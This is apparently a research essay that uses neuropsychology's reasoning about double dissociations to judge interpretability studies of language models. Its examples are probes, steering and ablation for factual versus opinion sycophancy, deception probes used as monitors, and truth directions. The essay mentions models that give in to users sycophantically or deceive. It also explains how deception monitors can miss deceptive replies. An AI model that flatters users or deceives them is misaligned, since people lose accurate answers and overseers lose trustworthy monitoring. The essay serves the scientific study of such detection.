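Teuber wrote that a double dissociation is "what is needed for conclusive proof" that a function is specific to an area. Lawrence Weiskrantz, another neuropsychologist, objected in 1968 that the conclusion does not follow logically. He later called the inference "a pragmatic argument, but no less valuable for that". His objection applies to nearly all reasoning from evidence to theory, so double dissociations can still be used as evidence, though not as proof.

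*What Do Double Dissociations Prove?* (Van Orden, Pennington and Stone, 2001), one of several skeptical papers that Davies discusses, raises the more troublesome objection that the method assumes the modularity it is supposed to reveal. To interpret a dissociation, researchers need "pure" cases, in which damage has affected only one module, but they need a theory of the modules to decide which cases are pure. Proponents of rival theories have never agreed on fixed criteria for purity. Researchers keep adding reasons to exclude patients as they look for purer cases, and each new set of pure cases tends to lead them to divide the mind into more modules.

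Studies of behavior subtypes could also keep dividing behaviors into smaller ones, because the method has no rule for when to stop. For example, someone who divided opinion sycophancy into sycophancy about political opinions and about artistic ones would probably find that probes transferred imperfectly between those too.

Goldberg's *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy* points out that weak dissociations, which suggest that functions change gradually across the cortex, are far more common than strong ones. The argument for modules becomes circular if researchers treat the weak cases as uninformative and don't count the ordinary patients they examined to find a few striking ones.

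Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, accepts the dissociations and asks how much of the underlying system has to differ. If two tasks rely on the same mechanism but each also needs one tiny component of its own, damage to either component will ruin one task and spare the other. The double dissociation can be arbitrarily extreme even though the tasks share nearly everything. Chater compares this to allergies. One person can eat peanuts but not prawns, and another the reverse, so someone who knew nothing about anatomy might wrongly conclude that people digest the two foods with separate systems.

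A double dissociation can arise even if neither task has a component of its own. In another of Chater's examples, one athlete has blisters from throwing the javelin and another from putting the shot. Each can still manage the other's event, because the two events put pressure on different parts of the same hand. Chater also describes two tasks that dissociate only because they have different back-up methods. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both normally use the legs and the right hand. A person with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write with it, while a person with injured legs can write from a chair but can't reach the fruit.

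Some of these examples weaken the inference more than others. The allergy case does involve two separate components, and Davies counts partly overlapping systems among the possible explanations of a double dissociation. The mistake there is to conclude that the tasks have different mechanisms because some component differs. The blackboard case is more serious because healthy people use the same parts for both tasks. In sycophancy, the equivalent of the allergy case would be a model that detects the user's displeasure and gives in by the same process in both subtypes, with small differences in how it retracts a fact or adopts an opinion. Intervening on one of those last steps could then produce a perfect double dissociation.

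Chater rejects a general rule for inferring separate systems from a double dissociation, but he does not conclude that patients' results are useless. Even a single dissociation can be strong evidence if a whole class of models cannot reproduce it.

### Davies's reply: the best explanation, not a deduction

Davies agrees that no such rule is valid and argues that neuropsychology never depended on one. He says its researchers reason as other scientists do, by listing explanations that could account for a pattern and choosing the one that is most probable on all the evidence and explains the most. This is a little generous as history, since Teuber did write of conclusive proof, and Shallice complained in 1988 that some explanations had come to be treated "illicitly as almost having the force of a logical inference". But it is a convincing account of how the argument should work, and it has the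 advantage that it can be quantified.

Let T1 be the theory that one system performs both tasks, T2 the theory that each task has its own system, and DD the discovery of a double dissociation. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, then gives:

odds of T2 after the discovery = likelihood ratio × odds of T2 before the discovery

Here the odds are the probability of T2 divided by that of T1. The likelihood ratio, Pr(DD | T2) / Pr(DD | T1), measures the strength of the evidence. It depends equally on how probable the double dissociation would be if there were two systems and how probable it would be if there were only one.

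Davies works through an example with invented probabilities and a brain that has only a left and a right side. If a single system occupies the whole brain (T1), two patients will show a double dissociation (DD) with probability 0.001. If there are two systems (T2), there is an even chance that both are spread over the whole brain, and the probability is again 0.001. Otherwise, each system has its own side. The probability is then 0.1 if the patients have damage on different sides and 0 if they have it on the same side, which averages to 0.05 if those two cases are equally likely. So Pr(DD | T2) = (0.001 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.0255, and the likelihood ratio is 25.5 in favor of two systems.

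This is substantial support for two systems, but other evidence can outweigh it. If a single system had been 100 times more probable than two systems beforehand, it would still be about four times more probable afterwards.

The evidence is stronger if we know that the two patients have damage on different sides. Pr(DD | T2) then rises to (0.001 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.0505, and the likelihood ratio rises to 50.5. Teuber's requirement of different lesion sites, which cognitive neuropsychology dropped, therefore nearly doubles the likelihood ratio in this example. This gain depends on each system being on the same side in both patients. If the systems were as likely to have swapped sides between the patients as not, the ratio would fall back to 25.5.

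Each of Chater's examples describes a way for largely shared machinery to produce a double dissociation. In the calculation, every plausible explanation of this kind raises Pr(DD | T1) and so weakens the evidence for separate systems. Simulations of damaged neural networks have added more such explanations.

### What counts as damage in a language model?

Baez and colleagues call their probe transfer test a "double dissociation method". Their results for Llama do resemble those of KT and WB, since each probe does well on one subtype and poorly on the other. But when KT misreads "pint", KT's reading system has failed, which is evidence that the damage affected something the system needs. When the factual probe ranks opinion replies poorly, the failure is in a classifier that the researchers built, not in the model. The model wrote those replies with all its components intact, before the researchers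 fitted the probe. Teuber's first step, from a failed task to a part that the task depends on, therefore has no counterpart in a transfer test.

| Method | Effect on the brain or model | What researchers score |
|---|---|---|
| Brain injury | Loses tissue | The patient's performance on each task |
| Probe transfer | None | The probe's ability to sort activations |
| Steering | Gains an added vector | How often the model shows each behavior |
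| Ablation | Loses a component or direction | How often the model shows each behavior |

Probe transfer is closer to brain imaging, in which researchers also read activity from an undamaged system. Machery argues in *Dissociations in Neuropsychology and Cognitive Neuroscience* (2012) that the usual inferences from imaging to the structure of the mind are weaker than those from dissociations. Chater extends the overlap argument to imaging, where two tasks can produce different peaks of activity because they use the same machinery to different degrees. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) similarly argues that matching language models' representations to brain activity can show that the representations are similar but not whether stages of processing are separable.

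Steering comes closer to a lesion because the researcher changes the model and then scores its behavior. In Teuber's definition, however, each patient performs normally on one of the tasks. The results of steering between the two subtypes in Llama fell well short of this standard, while Vennemeyer and colleagues' results for sycophantic agreement and praise came much closer.

A steering vector also adds something to the model, whereas a lesion removes something. Steering may therefore produce a behavior through a mechanism the model never uses on its own. In that case, selective steering would show that there are two ways to control the model, but not how it normally works. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) used both lesions and steering to imitate aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury. A classifier guided the lesions, and its training data limited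 their effects, while steering worked across a wide range of tasks. A selective result from one method may therefore not hold for the other.

Ablation is the closest counterpart to brain damage. A researcher would need to find one component whose removal reduces factual sycophancy and leaves opinion sycophancy unchanged, and another whose removal does the opposite. The researcher would have to measure both effects in the model's behavior. When Vennemeyer and colleagues removed directions from the activations, they first checked whether they could still detect each behavior, which again tests a classifier rather than what the model does. Ablation also has the advantage over injury that the removal is exact and other researchers can verify and repeat it. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* claims the same advantage for models that lack a component by design.

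### Do the assumptions hold for language models?

Universality matters less within a single model than it does among patients. KT's and WB's injuries occurred in different people, so neuropsychologists have to assume that the two had similar minds. With a model, a researcher can ablate one component, restore it, and ablate another, so both halves of the double dissociation come from the same system.

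The assumption of universality matters again when researchers generalize from one model to another, and here it looks doubtful. The contrast that Baez and colleagues found between Gemma and Llama suggests that the two models organize the same behaviors differently, although the wording of the replies may explain part of it. Even without that result, there is little reason to assume universality in advance, because Gemma and Llama come from different companies and differ in size and training, whereas healthy people share a species and much of their development. A single dissociation in one model and the reverse in another should therefore not count as a double dissociation, and a result in Llama is weak evidence about Gemma until someone repeats the test on Gemma.

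Subtractivity is easier to satisfy for ablation than for brain injury. If the researcher doesn't change the remaining weights, the model can't learn a new way to perform the task, though it may already have a back-up, as in Chater's blackboard example. Retraining after the ablation would violate the assumption, because the model could then learn a new method. Steering violates it even without retraining.

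Modularity has some support at a coarse level. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports that damage to the feed-forward layers (the multilayer perceptrons) led to vague or formulaic text that drifted away from the prompt, while damage to attention caused a different set of language problems. This shows a division of labor between types of component, but it does not show that two kinds of sycophancy depend on separate components.

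The evidence is less clear for mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Damaging particular experts can have quite local effects. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) cautions that it is unclear whether these effects reflect modular functions or are partly due to the routing.

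Goldberg's complaint about discarded cases is also more serious for models than for patients, because a researcher can try thousands of combinations of layer, component and strength in an afternoon, and a few may look selective by chance. Vennemeyer and colleagues reported the share of layers at which steering was clearly selective, the kind of count Goldberg found missing from neuropsychology.

Davies's formula also applies to transfer tests, with failed transfer in place of the double dissociation. Suppose that probes fail to transfer 90% of the time between subtypes with separate mechanisms and 50% of the time between subtypes that share one. The likelihood ratio would be only 1.8, so failed transfer would be weak evidence for separate mechanisms. If probes failed only 2% of the time between subtypes that share a mechanism, the ratio would be 45, and failed transfer would be strong evidence.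 The studies of sycophancy and deception don't estimate the real percentages. The failure rate for shared mechanisms matters most, and it will be high if probes often fail for other reasons, such as one subtype being harder to detect than the other.

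## Can unequal difficulty alone produce failed or one-way transfer?

Unequal difficulty can make transfer much better one way than the other, even if a model represents both subtypes along the same direction. It can also make a probe's score fall sharply when the probe moves to a harder subtype. Unequal difficulty alone cannot explain poor transfer both ways between two subtypes that probes detect equally well. Psychologists worked out much of this reasoning decades ago, in arguments about patients and memory experiments.

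### Resource artefacts

Teuber worried that a patient might lose sight and keep touch only because sight is more vulnerable. The general problem is that tasks differ in the resources they need, which Shallice (1991), in *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, lists among the artefacts that can mislead researchers. An injury that halves a mental resource may leave enough for one task but too little for another, producing a single dissociation even though both tasks use the same resource.

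A shared resource can produce something that looks like a double dissociation. Suppose performance on task 1 holds up under light damage and then collapses, while performance on task 2 declines steadily. Patient A has lost 20% of the resource and scores 95% on task 1 and 80% on task 2. Patient B has lost 60% and scores 10% and 40%. A does better on task 1 than on task 2, and B shows the reverse. But A outperforms B on both tasks, as expected if B has more damage. Bullinaria warns against inferring modules from this pattern. The reading patients KT and WB do not fit it, because neither outperformed the other on everything.

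To reduce the risk, Shallice recommends relying on "classical" dissociations, in which the patient performs one task normally, and "strong" ones, in which the patient performs one task far better than the other. He also argues that the artefacts can't be a serious problem overall, because findings from patients tend to agree with those from healthy people. But Dunn and Kirsner (1988) point out in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* that a single process can mimic both single and double dissociations.

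### Some tests reveal a deficit better than others

Tests can also make a general deficit look like a specific one. Loren and Jean Chapman noticed this in research on schizophrenia. Patients tended to do worse than healthy people on almost every task, so researchers looked for tasks on which patients did especially badly, but the findings kept contradicting one another. In a 1984 retrospective, *This Week's Citation Classic*, the Chapmans explained that a general deficit produces the largest gap on the tests with the greatest reliability and variance, which tend to be tests with items of medium difficulty.

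The same deficit can lower scores by different amounts on items of different difficulty. Suppose an illness lowers everyone's ability by one standard deviation, and chances of success follow a normal curve. On an item that healthy people get right 50% of the time, patients will succeed 16% of the time. On an item that healthy people get right 98% of the time, patients will succeed about 85% of the time. The drop is 34 points on the harder item and 13 on the easier one, so a researcher could easily conclude that the illness mainly affects whatever the harder item measures. Reliability also matters, because a test that depends mostly on luck can't separate any two groups well.

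In their original paper, Chapman and Chapman estimated that such artefacts clouded the findings of most studies of this kind. They advised researchers to match tasks on reliability, score distribution and item difficulty, using only healthy people. If the tasks are equally sensitive in healthy people, a larger deficit on one is harder to dismiss as an artefact.

A difference in sensitivity between two tests can sometimes strengthen the evidence for a specific deficit. *Proactive and reactive cognitive control and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex dysfunction* reports that people with schizophrenia had trouble with a test of keeping a cue in mind but did relatively well on the Stroop test, which requires ignoring a misleading word. The researchers estimated how much of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. On the trials that mattered most for errors, that amount was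 more than five times larger for the Stroop test. The Stroop test should therefore have been more likely to reveal a general deficit, so the difference in sensitivity could not easily explain why the deficit appeared on the other test.

For probes, the in-domain score serves the same purpose as the healthy group's score. It shows how easily a probe can separate the two classes within each subtype, before any transfer. To compare two transfer losses fairly, a researcher can first match the subtypes on in-domain AUC, for example by leaving out the most obvious cases of the easier subtype.

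### Losses that depend on the scale

Comparing two losses also requires a scale, and the choice of scale can change the answer. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment in which the probability of a correct answer drops more between 5 and 20 seconds in one condition than in another. Whether people forget faster in the first condition depends on how that probability relates to what researchers want to measure, such as the quality of the stored information. Loftus drew four plausible curves relating the two. With two of them, quality also declined faster in the first condition. With another, it declined equally fast in both, and with the last, more slowly in the first.

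Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give the example of a 100-kilometer trip, on which speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. Equal increases in speed therefore save unequal amounts of time. Ceiling and floor effects, in which scores bunch up near the top or bottom of a scale, are familiar cases of the same problem, but the paper shows that it can arise far from either end.

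AUC has this problem too. If a probe's scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in each class, then AUC = Φ(g/√2), where g is the difference between the class means in standard deviations and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An AUC of 0.91 corresponds to g = 1.90 and an AUC of 0.98 to g = 2.90, so when the AUC is near 1, a large change in g changes it only slightly.

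When Gemma's sycophancy probes are transferred, the factual probe loses 0.07 in AUC and the opinion probe loses 0.06. In terms of gaps, they lose about 1.0 and 0.5. The factual probe therefore loses slightly more or about twice as much, depending on the scale, and neither scale is the correct one.

Loftus showed that crossovers, in which the order of two conditions reverses, are the patterns that survive any change of scale that preserves the order of the scores. If the factual probe does better on factual sycophancy and the opinion probe does better on opinion sycophancy, no such change can remove the reversal. Both Gemma and Llama show this crossover, although Gemma's depends on a difference of only 0.02 on opinion sycophancy.

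### How noise makes transfer one-sided

In one brain-imaging study, classifiers trained on responses to written digits could also tell apart responses to different numbers of dots, but classifiers trained on dots failed with digits. The researchers took this one-way transfer as support for a theory in which only some of the neurons that respond to quantities of dots have also learned to respond to digits.

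van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*, tested a simpler explanation, that one dataset is noisier than the other. They simulated a brain region as a grid of 900 voxels, the small volumes that a scanner measures. Of these, 392 carried information. Half of them responded twice as strongly to condition 1 as to condition 2, and the other half did the reverse. The researchers created two datasets with this same pattern, each with 16 trials per condition, and added random noise. They then varied the signal-to-noise ratio of each dataset separately, trained a classifier on one, and tested it on the other. They repeated the simulation 20 times at each setting with two common types of linear classifier.

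When the two datasets were equally noisy, transfer was equal in both directions. When their noise levels differed substantially, training on the noisier dataset and testing on the cleaner one worked better than the reverse. When one dataset had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.05 and the other had one above 0.4, accuracy differed by more than 10 percentage points between the two directions. The true patterns were identical in both datasets, so one-way transfer cannot by itself show that two representations differ.

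The researchers also varied which voxels were informative. If the two datasets' informative voxels overlapped only partly, asymmetry appeared at smaller differences in noise. If one dataset's informative voxels were a small subset of the other's, training on the dataset with fewer informative voxels worked better, even when both were equally noisy. The theory about digits and dots could therefore still be right. But van den Hurk and Op de Beeck argue that researchers should infer that one set of informative voxels is a subset of the other only after showing that the two datasets are about equally noisy. In most published cases of asymmetry, one dataset was clearly noisier.

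They recommend reporting transfer in both directions and using the better result to judge whether two representations are similar. This makes sense when the question is whether the representations share anything, because the poorer result may only reflect a difference in noise. The advice also makes it harder to claim that two representations are distinct, since a researcher must then explain the better result as well as the poorer one.

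### The same effect in a difference-in-means probe

A short derivation shows the effect for the kind of vector used in studies of language models. Suppose activations have D dimensions and the model represents two subtypes along the same unit vector u. In each subtype, the means of the two classes are a distance d apart along u. Activations vary randomly around those means with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension.

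1. A researcher averages n training examples from each class and subtracts one average from the other. The result is v = d_train u + e, where e is the error from using a limited sample. The error has a variance of 2/n in each dimension, so its squared length is about 2D/n.
2. The error is almost perpendicular to u, so the squared length of v is about d_train² + 2D/n.
3. The researcher scores new examples by their position along v. A positive and a negative example differ in score by d_train × d_test on average.
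4. Each score has a variance equal to the squared length of v, so the difference between two scores has twice that variance.
5. The AUC is the chance that the positive example scores higher:

AUC ≈ Φ( d_train × d_test / √(2(d_train² + 2D/n)) )

The formula needs realistic numbers. The activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct have 4,096 dimensions. Baez and colleagues trained their probes on 80% of their examples, which is 400 per class. Take a weak subtype with a gap of 1.5 and a strong subtype with a gap of 4. The AUCs are then:

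| Probe trained on | Tested on weak subtype | Tested on strong subtype |
|---|---|---|
| Weak subtype, 400 examples per class | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Strong subtype, 400 examples per class | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Either subtype, unlimited examples | 0.86 | 1.00 |

Transfer from weak to strong (0.81) is better than transfer from strong to weak (0.76), as in the brain-imaging simulations. The probe trained on the weak subtype is less aligned with the true direction (its cosine is 0.31, compared with 0.66 for the probe trained on the strong subtype). But it is tested on the strong subtype, which is much easier to classify, and this more than makes up for its poorer alignment.

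The two fitted vectors would have a cosine of only about 0.21, even though both estimate the same underlying direction. Two vectors fitted to separate samples of the same weak subtype would have an even lower cosine, about 0.10. A low cosine can therefore result from too few examples. Researchers can check for this by fitting vectors to separate halves of one subtype's data and comparing them.

### What to compare a transfer score with

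A row comparison, which compares one probe's scores on its own subtype and on the other, is misleading in this example. The strong subtype's probe falls from 0.97 to 0.76, which looks like a failure to generalize, while the weak subtype's probe rises from 0.63 to 0.81. Even with unlimited examples, where both probes find the true direction exactly, the strong subtype's probe still falls from 1.00 to 0.86 because the classes in the weak subtype overlap more.

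A column comparison compares each transfer score with the score of the target subtype's own probe. On the weak subtype, the transferred probe scores 0.76 and the subtype's own probe scores 0.63, so transfer has not failed. On the strong subtype, the transferred probe scores 0.81, well below the 0.97 of the subtype's own probe. This loss comes from the poor estimate of the direction and disappears as the number of training examples grows. The comparison therefore corrects for a hard test but not for a badly fitted probe. If a loss remains, the researcher can train on more examples and see whether it shrinks.

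The formula also limits what unequal difficulty can do. Call the number inside Φ z. It is the product of one factor that depends only on the training data and another that depends only on the test data. If two subtypes share a direction, this has two consequences, apart from sampling error:

- The same probe must be better on both subtypes. In the example, the strong subtype's probe wins in both columns, just as patient A outperformed patient B on both tasks. A crossover, in which each probe is best on its own subtype, cannot occur.
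- Multiplying the two transfer values of z must give the same result as multiplying the two in-domain values. In the example, both products are 0.63. Two subtypes with high in-domain scores can't both have poor transfer, because the products would not match.

If the cosine between the true directions is c, each transfer value of z is multiplied by c. The ratio of the two products is then c², which gives a rough estimate of the angle between the directions after allowing for unequal difficulty. These rules still hold if the subtypes differ in noise level or number of training examples, as long as the noise is spread evenly across dimensions.

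### How well this fits the published results

In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the difference in difficulty correctly predicts which way deception probes transfer better. Luikham reports an in-domain AUC of 1.000 for instructed deception and 0.981 for spontaneous deception, so spontaneous deception is noisier. Probes trained on spontaneous deception reached an AUC of 0.999 on instructed deception, compared with 0.918 in the reverse direction.

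Luikham offers similar explanations. Spontaneous deception may leave subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them can easily detect cruder ones. The labels for spontaneous deception were also noisier because they came from a judge model rather than the prompt, and this may have kept the probe from relying on incidental features of the setting.

Noise does not account for all of the loss. If the two kinds of deception shared one direction, a probe trained on the cleaner, instructed kind should detect spontaneous deception at least as well as a probe trained on the same number of spontaneous examples. The instructed probe scored 0.918, while the spontaneous probe scored 0.981. Part of this difference could arise because the best instructed probe was trained on the last token of the prompt, but Luikham applied it to the tokens of the reply. Apart from that, the fitted directions must differ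 by more than noise.

For sycophancy, we can calculate the formula's predictions from the in-domain scores that Baez and colleagues report. The table compares their transfer scores with two predictions. One assumes that the subtypes share a direction, and the other assumes two directions with the cosine that best fits the scores (0.71 for Gemma and 0.28 for Llama).

| Model | Transfer | Observed AUC | Predicted, one direction | Predicted, two directions |
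|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Factual to opinion | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Gemma | Opinion to factual | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Llama | Factual to opinion | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Llama | Opinion to factual | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.65 |

In Gemma, opinion sycophancy is the noisier subtype, with an in-domain AUC of 0.93 compared with 0.98 for factual sycophancy. If unequal difficulty alone explained the results, probes should transfer better from opinion to factual sycophancy, but they transferred better the other way. The evidence against this prediction is not overwhelming, because each test set had only about 50 examples per class. A single AUC near 0.9 therefore has a standard error of about 0.03, and averaging over five runs might halve that. Still, the observed difference was 0.04 in the opposite direction, so a true difference in the predicted direction would be surprising.

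In Llama, the in-domain scores are almost equal (0.91 and 0.92), so the subtypes are already matched in the way the Chapmans recommended. If only unequal difficulty could hurt transfer, the probes would transfer well in both directions. The observed transfer scores are far lower than that, so a difference in how hard the two kinds of sycophancy are to detect does not explain the failure in Llama.

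The difference between Llama's two transfer scores, 0.61 and 0.70, also remains unexplained, because the formula predicts equal scores even with two directions. Some of the difference may be chance. Another possibility, following van den Hurk and Op de Beeck, is that the features that mark opinion sycophancy are a subset of those that mark factual sycophancy. Llama meets their condition of similar noise levels, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

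These predictions assume that the probes use a difference in means and that activations vary equally in every dimension. Baez and colleagues instead fitted their probes by logistic regression, which can give different directions, and real activations do not vary equally. If they did, Gemma's two steering vectors could have had a cosine of only about 0.4, but the researchers measured 0.84, so the error in real vectors is probably smaller than the formula assumes. With less error, the predictions for a shared direction would move toward the target subtypes' own in-domain scores. For Llama these are 0.92 and 0.91, so its poor transfer would be just as hard to explain.

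### When only the threshold moves

A probe can also appear to fail because its threshold is in the wrong place. The probe labels a reply deceptive if the reply's score reaches the threshold. The constant b in w · h + b sets this threshold to suit the training subtype. If all the scores in another subtype are lower by the same amount, the probe will still rank deceptive replies above honest ones, but too few deceptive replies will reach the threshold.

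Suppose the probe scores deceptive replies 3 units higher than honest ones on average, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class and a cutoff halfway between the two averages. The probe then labels 93% of each class correctly. If every score drops by 2.5 units on a new subtype, it labels virtually all honest replies correctly but only 16% of deceptive ones. Its balanced accuracy falls from 93% to 58%, but its AUC stays at 0.98 because the order of the scores has not changed.

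Luikham's three-way probe, which sorted replies into fabrication, omission and honesty, behaved much like this. After training on instructed deception, it correctly labeled only 16.4% of fabrications in the spontaneous setting. But it also correctly labeled 99.5% of honest replies there, so it mislabeled at most 0.5% of them as fabrications. A probe with no information about fabrication would apply that label to both kinds of reply equally often. If the scores follow normal curves with equal spread, these rates imply a gap of at least 1.6 standard deviations and an AUC of about 0.87. The 16.4% figure therefore exaggerates how much information the probe lost.

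The same problem may explain why the simpler probe for honesty and deception scored exactly at chance at layers 20 and 25, since a probe that gives every reply the same label has a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Luikham warns that balanced accuracy can hide such a collapse. An AUC would show whether the probe still ranked the replies correctly at those layers, but Luikham gives AUCs only for layer 35.

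A threshold could shift because the prompts in the two settings differ. An instruction to deceive and a tempting situation may shift all of the model's activations, whether or not the reply is honest. Luikham found some sign of this, as the deception directions became more similar after the direction that separates the two settings was removed.

A misplaced threshold is a real failure in a probe used as a monitor, because the probe will miss deceptive replies. But it is much easier to fix than a wrong direction. A few labeled examples of the new subtype may be enough to reset the threshold, and subtracting each subtype's average activation can help if both subtypes contain similar proportions of honest and deceptive replies. If either correction restores the probe's accuracy, the direction had already transferred.

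## Can subtypes share a mechanism when their probes do not transfer?

Subtypes can share a mechanism even when their probes do not transfer. The probes may miss a shared signal because the random variation in the activations differs between the subtypes, or because each dataset contains its own cues to the label, such as typical wording. The shared signal may also occupy more than one dimension, which is how researchers explained a well-known failure of probes for truth. Any of these could explain why sycophancy probes transfer poorly in both directions in Llama, which unequal difficulty cannot explain.

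### A probe's weights depend on noise as well as signal

If one sensor on a person's head records a brain signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat, the best way to recover the brain signal is to subtract the second reading from the first. A good classifier therefore gives both sensors equally large weights. Anyone who took those weights to show where the brain signal is present would wrongly conclude that it reaches both sensors.

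The example comes from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013). In another example in the paper, a channel with no information about the class gets twice the weight of the informative channel. The informative channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the weighted combination has a correlation of 0.92.

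Haufe and colleagues call such weights a filter, as opposed to a pattern, which is the trace a signal leaves in the data. A filter w has to cancel noise as well as amplify the signal, so it can point well away from the pattern. Multiplying w by the data's covariance matrix Σ gives the pattern a ∝ Σw. A difference in means is already a pattern. Baez and colleagues fitted their probes by logistic regression but built their steering vectors from differences in means, so they were comparing filters in their probe experiments and patterns when they computed cosine similarities.

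Two subtypes with the same pattern can have very different filters. Suppose activations have two coordinates. In both subtypes, positive examples average 1 higher than negative ones in coordinate one, and the two classes have the same average in coordinate two. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, and the correlation between the noise in the two coordinates is +0.9 in subtype A and −0.9 in subtype B.

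1. The best linear probe is w = Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is now the covariance of the noise and δ = (1, 0) is the difference in means. This gives a direction of (1, −0.9) for A and (1, 0.9) for B. Each probe uses coordinate two only to cancel noise in coordinate one.
2. The cosine between the two probes is (1 − 0.81) / (1 + 0.81) = 0.10.
3. On its own subtype, each probe separates the class averages by 1, and its scores have a variance of 1 + 0.81 − 1.62 = 0.19. The classes are therefore 2.29 standard deviations apart, and the AUC is 0.95.
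4. On the other subtype, the same weights add noise instead of cancelling it. The variance rises to 1 + 0.81 + 1.62 = 3.43, the classes are only 0.54 standard deviations apart, and the AUC is 0.65.

| Probe | AUC on A | AUC on B |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe for A | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Best probe for B | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Difference in means, from either | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The first two rows look like Llama's transfer matrix, where the transfer scores are 0.61 and 0.70, even though the signal is identical in A and B. The difference in means is a worse detector than either subtype's own probe, but its score does not drop in transfer.

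Noise in real activations is far from even. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively vary along fewer than 100 directions in a space of 8,192 dimensions. They therefore compared probes with a cosine that gives more weight to directions in which the test data vary:

w_A · Σw_B / √( (w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B) )

This weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUC between their datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is less surprising given that the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A transferred probe whose scores closely follow those of the target's own probe will rank the examples in much the same order. The measure is useful for predicting transfer, but it can't be used to distinguish a difference in noise from a difference in signal.

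Something about the average activations, and not just the noise, must differ between Llama's two datasets. If only the noise differed, the two difference-in-means vectors would point the same way, apart from small-sample error. But their cosine was −0.11, whereas the same number of examples gave +0.84 in Gemma.

### Cues that belong to the dataset

The averages will differ if sycophantic replies also have a feature that varies by subtype. A model that gives in about a fact may apologize for an error, while one that gives in about an opinion may praise the user's insight. A probe trained on the first kind of reply will use the apology as well as any general signal of giving in, since both predict the label, but the apology won't help it detect the second kind.

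Baez and colleagues ran a text-only classifier as a control, which shows how much of a probe's performance could come from wording. In Llama, the classifier's AUC on factual sycophancy was 0.88, which corresponds to a separation of 1.66 standard deviations between the classes, compared with 1.90 for the probe. On opinion sycophancy, its AUC was 0.84, or 1.41 standard deviations, compared with 1.99 for the probe. In Gemma, the classifier achieved more than 90% of the probe's separation on both subtypes.

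Are these cues large enough to explain Llama's failed transfer? Suppose a shared signal separates the classes by *a* standard deviations in both subtypes, and each subtype also has its own cue that separates the classes by *b* standard deviations. Suppose also that the noise in the signal and the cues is independent.

1. The best probe for a subtype combines the signal with that subtype's cue and separates the classes by √(a² + b²).
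2. On the other subtype, the first cue contributes only noise, and the separation falls to a² / √(a² + b²).
3. Transfer therefore keeps a fraction a² / (a² + b²) of the original separation.

In Llama this fraction is about 0.28, and the in-domain separation is about 1.94. Solving for the two unknowns gives a = 1.03 and b = 1.65. The shared signal alone would have an AUC of 0.77, and each cue alone would have 0.88. The text-only classifier did about as well as such a cue, so wording is roughly strong enough to explain all of the lost transfer, even with a moderately strong shared signal. Cues also make the difference-in-means vectors less similar, which a difference in noise does not.

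This calculation shows only what is possible. It assumes that the two subtypes share no telltale words, but some, such as "you're right", probably occur in both. Wording is also part of the behavior, because a model has to use words of concession to concede a point. A simple test would be to train the text classifier on one subtype and try it on the other. If it failed as badly as the probe, wording could explain the probe's failure, and if it transferred well, wording would be an unlikely cause. Baez and colleagues report the classifier's scores only within each subtype. They controlled for topic and several other features besides reply length, but they acknowledge that subtle differences probably remain.

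Cues can also make transfer succeed. The paper's four example conversations all come from Gemma. Its factual concession begins "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" and its opinion concession begins "You're right to push back." Both replies in which it keeps its position begin "Okay, I understand you disagree." Four examples are a small sample, but if they are typical, a probe that detected only these opening phrases would transfer well between the subtypes. Gemma's high transfer scores would then be weak evidence that it represents the two kinds of sycophancy in the same way.

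Sometimes the cue is in the token whose activation researchers read. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) compared pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". If the sentence stops at its last word, the activations there differ partly because "star" and "planet" are different words. Adding a period gives both sentences the same final token. Without the period, the AUC at the embedding layer, before the model had computed anything, averaged 0.534 across six models, when it should have been exactly 0.5. A single direction also did almost as well as a full probe, with an average gap of 0.016 instead of 0.094, so truth looked more one-dimensional than it was.

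### When the shared signal has more than one dimension

Early researchers of truth in language models trained probes to distinguish the activations for true and false statements, using simple statements such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany." Many hoped to find a single direction for truth. Then Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, such as "Berlin is not the capital of Germany." One could have concluded that the model represents truth separately for affirmative and negated statements.

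Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed a different explanation. They found that the activations of true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional space. One of its directions, t_G, marks truth in general. The other, t_P, marks truth in opposite ways depending on polarity, which means whether the statement is affirmative or negated. Apart from noise and an average for each topic, an activation is:

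h = τ t_G + τp t_P

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The truth direction is therefore t_G + t_P for affirmative statements and t_G − t_P for negated ones. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular and have lengths G and P, the cosine between the two truth directions is (G² − P²) / (G² + P²).

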